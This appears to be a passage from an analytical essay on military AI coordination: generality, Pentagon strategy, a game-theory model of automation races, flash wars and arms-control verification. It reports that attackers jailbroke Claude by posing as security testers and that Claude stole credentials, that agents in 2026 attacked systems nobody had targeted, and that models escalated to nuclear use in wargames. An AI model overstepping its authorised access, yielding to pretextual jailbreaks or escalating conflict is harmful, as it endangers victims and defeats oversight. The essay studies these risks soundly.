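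### What speed does, and what novelty does

A short time budget affects question 4, because a system with no time to ask a person has to act without asking. But it does not require the system to handle unscripted situations or new kinds of goals. Those requirements come from novelty and breadth, so speed alone can produce a fast but narrow system, as it did with the jammer.

A fast coordinator can choose among a huge number of tools without general judgement. Drexler describes software that represents tasks and services as long lists of numbers, arranged so that each task lies close to the services that suit it. The coordinator picks the closest service. One method for finding the closest match searched more than ten million entries in milliseconds on a single processor, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. If no existing service is close enough, a slower system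 develops a new one, and only that system needs broad ability.

Suppose a network defence team receives 1,000 alerts a day and has a suitable stored response for 98 percent of them. If each of the other 20 takes an analyst ten minutes, the work takes 200 minutes a day, which one person can manage. Making the stored responses a hundred times faster wouldn't change the analyst's workload. But if 20 percent of the alerts were new, handling them would take 33 hours a day, or at least five analysts working full shifts. If the new alerts couldn't wait ten minutes, adding analysts wouldn't help, and the team would need a general model or a safe holding action, such as disconnecting the affected machine.

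The share of new cases matters much more in this example than the speed of each response. That share depends on how often the enemy changes methods, so an enemy that changes them quickly does create pressure for a more general system. If people need three days to write a new rule, the rules are out of date 10 percent of the time when the enemy changes methods every 30 days, and 75 percent of the time when it changes them every four days.

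That is the best case for the fourth premise, that coordination against an adaptive opponent needs general judgement. But the two sides adapt over days, even if each exchange lasts milliseconds. A general model that wrote the new rule in an hour would leave the defence out of date only about 1 percent of the time. A person could spend another hour checking the rule, and a narrow system could then apply it. The state would use a general model to write the rules without giving it control of the defence.

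### Why designers may choose a general model anyway

Designers may choose a general model even where a narrow coordinator would be enough, because it saves them work. A general model can read messages in ordinary language and work out what to do with them. To coordinate 20 narrow controllers, designers then only have to connect each one to the model, instead of writing rules for up to 190 pairs.

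The GTG-1002 campaign is a partial test of this. Anthropic found that the attackers' custom work went into integration, so they still had to connect the tools themselves even with a general model. They built separate servers to let Claude run commands, operate a web browser, analyse code, test for flaws and confirm that an exploit had worked. That makes five connections, compared with ten if every pair of tools had to be connected, so by this count the general model saved them little work. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much work a hand-written coordinator would have taken, so we can't tell from its finding how much the model saved.

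The credential theft that Google described in September is better evidence. ITPro reports that the attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run the campaign. The chatbot, a general model, also did much of the work of connecting the tools, all within six hours. But if connecting tools has become that easy, it has become easier with a narrow coordinator too, because a chatbot can write an ordinary script as easily as a framework for agents.

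General coordinators also have a drawback that may not show up until later. Engineers who connect two systems by hand write a specification that testers can check, but when one agent writes to another in ordinary language, nobody knows in advance what the message will contain. Richard and colleagues give the example of subagents that produce a workable supply plan, a sound strike option and a well-aimed intelligence plan, each assuming different force positions and timetables. The clash appears only when the coordinator combines them. Staff officers used to catch such problems by talking to each other, but in this design the coordinator replaces those conversations.

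Testing individual decisions doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, a coordinator proposes to move two units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other protects the main attack, and moving it would leave the attack unprotected an hour before it begins. A tester who sorts decisions by type would put both under "move a unit" and might check only the harmless one.

Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and infer most of these problems from how such systems work, but they cite a 2026 review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same system. A military that bought one of those seven couldn't be sure that the coordination had helped. Buyers may go ahead anyway, because they can see the savings in engineering work from the first day.

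### When one domain isn't enough

Autonomy alone doesn't make any of these systems a general agent, because a system that is good at only one thing isn't general. If exploit_agent ran for ten years without human involvement, for example, it would still only break into computers.

The boundaries of a domain are less clear. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude wrote attack code, mapped networks, documented its work for the next operator and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Calling all of this "hacking" treats the work of several professions as one domain. Military command is broader still, since it includes supplies, strikes and intelligence. A coordinator that handled all of command well would be general enough to raise most of the worries about general agents, even if it couldn't do non-military tasks.

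The objection also treats the framework and the model inside it as the same thing. Claude could have drafted a supply plan, but the framework connected it only to hacking tools. A more useful measure of generality is how much work giving the system a new kind of goal would take. A fully general coordinator would need only a new instruction. The GTG-1002 framework would need new connections and prompts, which might take days, and an adaptive jammer would need new training and probably new hardware.

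By that measure, a system built around a general model can be narrow today but close to becoming general. It is narrow mostly because of what its owners have connected it to, so a state that wants it to stay narrow has to control those connections and the credentials for them. Training a model to refuse certain jobs gives weaker protection. GTG-1002's operators got Claude to attack companies by claiming to work for security firms that were testing the companies' defences. But withholding credentials isn't a complete safeguard either, since Claude stole credentials in that campaign.

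## Whether rivalry leaves states a choice

A state can keep an AI coordinator narrow by limiting its connections and credentials, but according to the fifth premise, any state that does will be at a disadvantage against its rivals. Robert Work posed this premise as a question. Several governments have since answered it in writing, the United States most bluntly.

### What the United States has decided

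On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed a new AI strategy for the Pentagon. In it, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future", concludes that "speed wins", and ranks the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

This turns the fifth premise into policy, but the strategy is mostly about how quickly the Pentagon buys and installs software. Hegseth asked for monthly reports on how fast projects deploy, and wanted new commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. A new board can waive any requirement that Congress hasn't written into law, and the strategy lists testing and certification among possible obstacles. It offers no evidence of how fast rivals' machines make decisions. A military could install a new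 model every month and still have a person approve every strike. But 30 days leaves little time to learn how a new model behaves when it coordinates other systems.

The strategy also created Agent Network to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it.) The Department of War said in its June launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that the agents give commanders options within seconds but don't select or strike targets by themselves. Both descriptions can be true if the agents only assist the people who carry out a strike. The strategy's broader wording would also allow the agents to do more later without a new strategy.

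Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy doesn't mention ethical use but leaves in place the Pentagon's older preference for human control. Commanders could therefore differ on what that preference requires. New contracts must also permit "any lawful use" of the AI, so a supplier can't impose limits stricter than the law.

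Announcements like these cover systems at very different stages.

| Effort | Purpose | Latest public stage | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force Lexington's agents | Work on the Army's own networks | In use | Check an agent's work before the next task |
| Agent Network | Turn intelligence into options for commanders | Launched in June 2026, with no published results | Choose among the options |
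| ECHOTRIBBLE | Find and disable targets in computer networks | One bid chosen in October 2026, contract to follow | "Minimal human oversight" |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Unite the military's drone efforts | Planned, with first capability due by October 2027 | Not yet specified |

The agents in use are the most closely supervised. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command trains them in an isolated test environment before letting them into the Army's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none had strayed and that the Army would gradually reduce their guardrails. The Army had narrowed the bidders to two for Project Griffin, its larger effort to defend its networks with agents.

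Eubank had earlier told DefenseScoop that the command deliberately avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their running costs. That approach is somewhat at odds with an order to install the latest models within 30 days. Cost may limit the use of general coordinators even when policy encourages it.

ECHOTRIBBLE comes closest to letting machines run an attack. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a public slide in which the software starts from one laptop, looks for nearby devices and copies itself to three of them, including an iPad. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on leaked documents from the programme, including a statement to bidders that offensive missions were the main focus.

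The programme is weaker evidence for the speed argument than it looks. The software has to work in air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, so an outside operator couldn't send it instructions even with plenty of time. As with jammed drones, the lack of a connection can explain the autonomy without any need for speed. The programme also seems to be running late. The Army planned in its slides to have a prototype by about 23 November, six months after the start of work, but it didn't choose a bid until 8 October. If the work still takes six months, the prototype will arrive in spring 2027 at the earliest.

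Autonomous Warfare Command is even further off, and Congress has to authorise it. Its mission, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is about cheap uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The motive is at least partly to save money, as it is for criminals who let agents do their hacking.

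The number of agents a military has built is weak evidence about whether rivalry leaves states a choice. TechRadar reports that Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, but for routine office work on unclassified networks. The agents handled about 25,000 sessions a day, so most probably went unused on a typical day. They may still be hard to supervise. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that an intelligence security official said keeping track of every agent's performance was a major challenge.

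### China, Russia and Europe

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as approaching. In a 2021 position paper, China asked governments to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it runs without human involvement from start to finish, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed what people expected.

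If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, hardly any weapon would qualify, because few militaries want one they can't stop. An AI coordinator with an off switch would be allowed, so China could support a ban on unacceptable weapons and still automate most of a campaign.

Russia has argued in its working papers that existing humanitarian law is enough. It accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide what form the control takes, which gives other states nothing to enforce.

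European positions restrict autonomous weapons more tightly than other military AI. In 2018 the European Parliament called for a ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control, and France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons while allowing partly autonomous ones. But the EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military purposes. Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. In its 2025 defence review, it also planned a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027.

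None of these governments has announced that it will let AI run a war without people. This is only weak evidence against the fifth premise, because a government that had decided to do so would have good reasons to keep quiet.

### A game with two states

The fifth premise is about incentives, so we can test it with a simple game. Two rival states each decide whether to keep human approval or hand coordination to AI. If both keep approval, each scores zero. If only one hands coordination over, it gains an advantage *g* and its slower rival loses *l*. Any state that hands it over also loses *a* to accidents, whatever its rival does. If both hand it over, neither gets the advantage, and each loses a further *e* to escalation.

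| | Rival keeps approval | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 0 | −*l* |
| Hand over | *g* − *a* | −*a* − *e* |

Handing over is the better reply to a restrained rival if *g* is larger than *a*. It is the better reply to a rival that has already handed over if *l* is larger than *a* + *e*. The premise is true only if both conditions hold. The three cases below use invented values.

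| Case | *g* | *l* | *a* | *e* | If the rival keeps approval | If the rival hands over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Keep 0, hand over 3 | Keep −6, hand over −4 | Both hand over |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Keep 0, hand over −1 | Keep −6, hand over −4 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Restraint | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Keep 0, hand over −1 | Keep −6, hand over −8 | Both keep approval |

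The race case fits the premise. Each state does best by handing over, whatever its rival does, so both hand over and end at −4, even if they understand that both would be better off at zero.

In the trust case, mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable. If *p* is the chance that the rival hands over, keeping approval scores −6*p* on average and handing over scores −1 − 3*p*, so handing over is better when *p* exceeds one third. A state can therefore automate out of fear alone, even if its rival had no plans to do so. In September 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces must assume they will be "hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). That assumption is prudent for a soldier, but if rival governments also plan on it, each one's preparations give the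 other more reason to fear automation.

The restraint case is an answer to Work's question about machines that decide faster "even if they're bad". If they are bad enough, a state should not adopt them even when its rival does. It loses 6 when only the rival automates, but it would lose 8 if it automated too.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI competition is structured like the race case. Dasdan lists five conditions for such a trap: several independent players, a two-way choice that harms others, a higher payoff for not cooperating whatever the others do, a better outcome if everyone cooperated, and no easy way to enforce cooperation. Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as evidence, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

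That shows how quickly armies at war adopt a useful weapon, but not that they hand decisions to machines, since people piloted most of those drones. The higher-payoff condition is also the one in dispute, and it can hold for one action and fail for another, so states face many separate choices between approval and automation. The value of *a* is tiny for isolating an infected laptop and enormous for launching a nuclear missile, so the same two states can be in the race case for the first decision and the restraint case for the second.

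A state can also change some of the numbers without its rival's consent. It can separate its networks better and keep offline backups to reduce what it loses if it defends slowly. In the trust case, cutting *l* from 6 to 3 would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.

Raising *e* only partly removes the incentive to hand over. If *e* were 6 instead of 3, a state facing an automated rival would do better to hold back, at −6 instead of −7. But it would still gain 3 by handing over against a restrained rival, because escalation does no harm until both sides have automated. Each state would then want to hand over first and leave the other to hold back, so fear of escalation could make states automate sooner.

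### Flash wars

Paul Scharre calls the worst kind of escalation a "flash war". In a flash war, the autonomous systems of two rivals react to each other faster than people can step in, and a fight starts or grows although neither government wanted it. Scharre models the idea on the stock market crash of May 2010.

US regulators reconstructed the crash in a report that September. An investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then traded them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the investment firm's program sold faster.

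Some researchers dispute how much that one seller mattered. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders to mislead the market, including on the day of the crash. That makes the crash a closer comparison to war, because an enemy would also feed the machines false signals.

Two cyber defences could get into a similar loop. Suppose each answers a hostile probe with a response 10 percent stronger than the last. After 50 replies, the exchange is 117 times as intense as at the start. That takes less than a minute if each reply takes a second, but more than eight hours if an officer spends ten minutes on each, and in that time someone will probably telephone the other side. If each reply were 10 percent weaker than the last, the exchange would die out at any speed. So whether a fight grows depends on the rule for responding, which people may not have time to change if the exchange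 is fast.

Nobody can pause a war for both sides or cancel a missile strike, whereas a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone, and after the crash the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Physical limits would still slow many military clashes enough for people to intervene, because ships and aircraft move slowly and missiles run out. Cyber operations have fewer of these limits. No flash war is publicly known, so the size of *e* is a matter of judgement.

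In *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz (2019) warns that leaders who think a rival's weapons could defeat them very quickly have a reason to strike first in a crisis, before any machines interact. Horowitz also sees an opposing pressure, because commanders want weapons they can rely on and control. Both effects depend on what leaders believe, so boasting about machine speed could raise the danger even if the machines don't work.

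### Wargames with people and with language models

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a wargame in which experts played out a future conflict between China and the United States with its Asian allies. Both sides had many autonomous systems, whose speed led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. One game can show that this is possible but not how likely it is.

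Researchers have since used language models as the players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing among actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

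Newer models reasoned much better but were no more peaceful. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model gave in. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit but far more aggressive in games with one. If that pattern is general, replacing a rushed commander with a model may not stop time pressure from making decisions more aggressive.

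These results don't give a value for *e* either. The companies have released stronger models since, and a model that detects it is in a game may treat nuclear war as a move like any other. The players also started in a nuclear crisis, with many ways to escalate. A state could avoid the problem by never letting a model choose between war and peace, and still use the model to move tankers and reassign aircraft.

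### How much accidents cost

In 2026, AI agents from leading companies broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. This suggests *a* is substantial for agents that operate on other people's networks. Eubank's report that no Army agent has strayed doesn't contradict this, because the Army gave its agents narrow jobs on its own network and had people check them.

Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that the damage could be far greater with military hacking agents. An agent that copies itself across many machines is very hard to contain, so an accident may continue after the agent's owner notices it. The slide shows ECHOTRIBBLE copying itself in this way, to an iPad and two other computers. The Army couldn't send a stop order to copies inside an air-gapped network, so they would need a built-in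 expiry date or limit on copying.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his view is unlikely to be neutral, but the incidents lend his warning some support.

Accidents will probably become rarer as the technology improves, but in this game that can leave both states worse off. The race and restraint cases differ only in *a*, the harm from accidents. If better engineering cut *a* from 5 to 1, both states would hand over coordination to AI, and each would end at −4 instead of zero. The game leaves out the other benefits of safer machines, such as fewer mistaken strikes on civilians. Even so, a state shouldn't count on safer AI to reduce the pressure to hand over, because unreliability is one of the reasons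 for restraint.

The game also includes only the two rivals. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look at civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states. A government fighting for survival has more to lose by being slow, and it may not have enough trained staff to review a machine's decisions. Kempkey and colleagues think these pressures could push such governments to deploy AI systems they can't properly control. They call the idea plausible but highly conditional, because armies also want weapons that behave predictably.

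Smaller wars can also change the great powers' choices, partly because new weapons are tested in them. During the Cold War, a great power often had hours to restrain an ally before a clash spread. If the ally's systems act within minutes, its patron could be drawn into a war that neither government chose. In the terms of the game, the patron suffers from escalation even though it handed nothing over. Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of these effects, not their size, and regard their conclusions about losing control of AI as the most speculative.

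### Where states have held back

Nuclear weapons are a hard test for the fifth premise. The rivals are bitter enemies, and a leader may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, so if the premise is right, states will automate. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic retaliation system in the early 1980s and rejected it. The system it built, Perimeter, would leave the final decision to launch with a few officers in a deep bunker if a nuclear attack cut off the leadership.

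Perimeter also reduced the pressure to act quickly, because Soviet leaders who could be sure of retaliation after their own deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. They had little time to respond, so they automated part of the system and left the decision to people.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, because the harm from an accidental nuclear war would outweigh any advantage from a faster launch, so this is a decision where rivals can choose restraint. The statement doesn't provide for inspections or mention AI systems that advise leaders. A president with five minutes to respond to a false warning of a missile attack still controls the decision, but only in a narrow sense.

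American restraint on other weapons is easier to reverse. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. The Army is considering something similar for its cyber agents. Breaking Defense describes a wargame set in 2027, in which an Indo-Pacific crisis had grown into a cyber war against US military networks. Afterwards Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the amount of human involvement should vary with the situation. The Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

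That makes sense for a single army, because *l* rises when a war starts. But a rival can then learn little from a state's peacetime habits about what it will do in a war, and a rival that knows this will plan for the wartime settings.

International rules have advanced slowly. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed a declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not. In November the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules for autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

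The meeting ended on 21 November with a promise of further talks to develop new rules within two years. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, adds that the resulting instrument may not be legally binding.

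A refusal to sign doesn't prove that a state is in the race case. A government may expect others to cheat, or may prefer to keep its options open. A treaty would also leave out much of what the speed argument covers, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. An AI system that plans a whole campaign and then waits for an officer's signature would probably fall outside the rules, even if the officer signed everything.

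### What an inspector could check

Promises to keep people in the loop are harder to check than promises to limit missiles. Inspectors can count and measure missiles, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner can remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors leave. No military wants to show a rival the code that controls its weapons. Even a complete recording of an approval wouldn't show whether the person had thought about it, as the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described make clear.

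Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. For every attack, the state records the sensor images and the operator's commands in a file, then computes a short code from it. Any later change to the file would change the code. The state keeps the file secret but gives the code to an international body. If someone later questions the attack, the state has to produce a file that matches the code.

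This would make the record hard to alter afterwards, but it wouldn't stop a state from leaving some attacks out, or from having an operator press a button for the recording while the machine made the real choice. It would also work better for drone strikes, which leave wreckage that others can ask about, than for intrusions that the victim never notices.

In the trust case, checks like this don't have to be perfect. Suppose a state thinks there is a one in two chance that its rival has handed over. If inspectors would catch half of all violators and never accuse an innocent state, a clean report lowers that chance to one in three, which is the tipping point. Inspectors who catch slightly more than half would be enough to keep both sides restrained.

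The race case is much harder, because a state gains by handing coordination to AI even when it is certain that its rival has held back. Cheating gains the state 3, so inspections deter it only if the expected penalty is greater than 3. If inspections have a one in two chance of detecting cheating, the penalty has to be larger than 6. A rival could impose part of that penalty by automating in response, but only if it found out about the cheating.

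Some limits are easier to verify than a requirement for human approval. Other countries can see whether a state bases armed drones near a disputed border, how many it has, and whether it puts nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft. States could also agree to rule out certain results, such as disabling hospitals or power plants through cyberattacks, whether a person or a machine chose the target. Victims would notice a violation, though proving who was responsible could take months.

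Navies have long used agreements that regulate encounters rather than weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals and rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that met at sea, without limiting how many either side could have. In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) suggest a similar agreement for autonomous systems, along with areas that such systems would stay out of. A ship's crew can see whether a drone keeps its distance without knowing what controls it.

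An agreement like that would reduce *e*, which helps in the race case even if neither state gives up its machines. If *e* fell from 3 to 1, each state would end at −2 instead of −4. In the restraint case, though, the agreement could backfire. If *e* fell from 3 to zero, a state facing an automated rival would lose 5 by automating and 6 by holding back, so it would have a new reason to automate.
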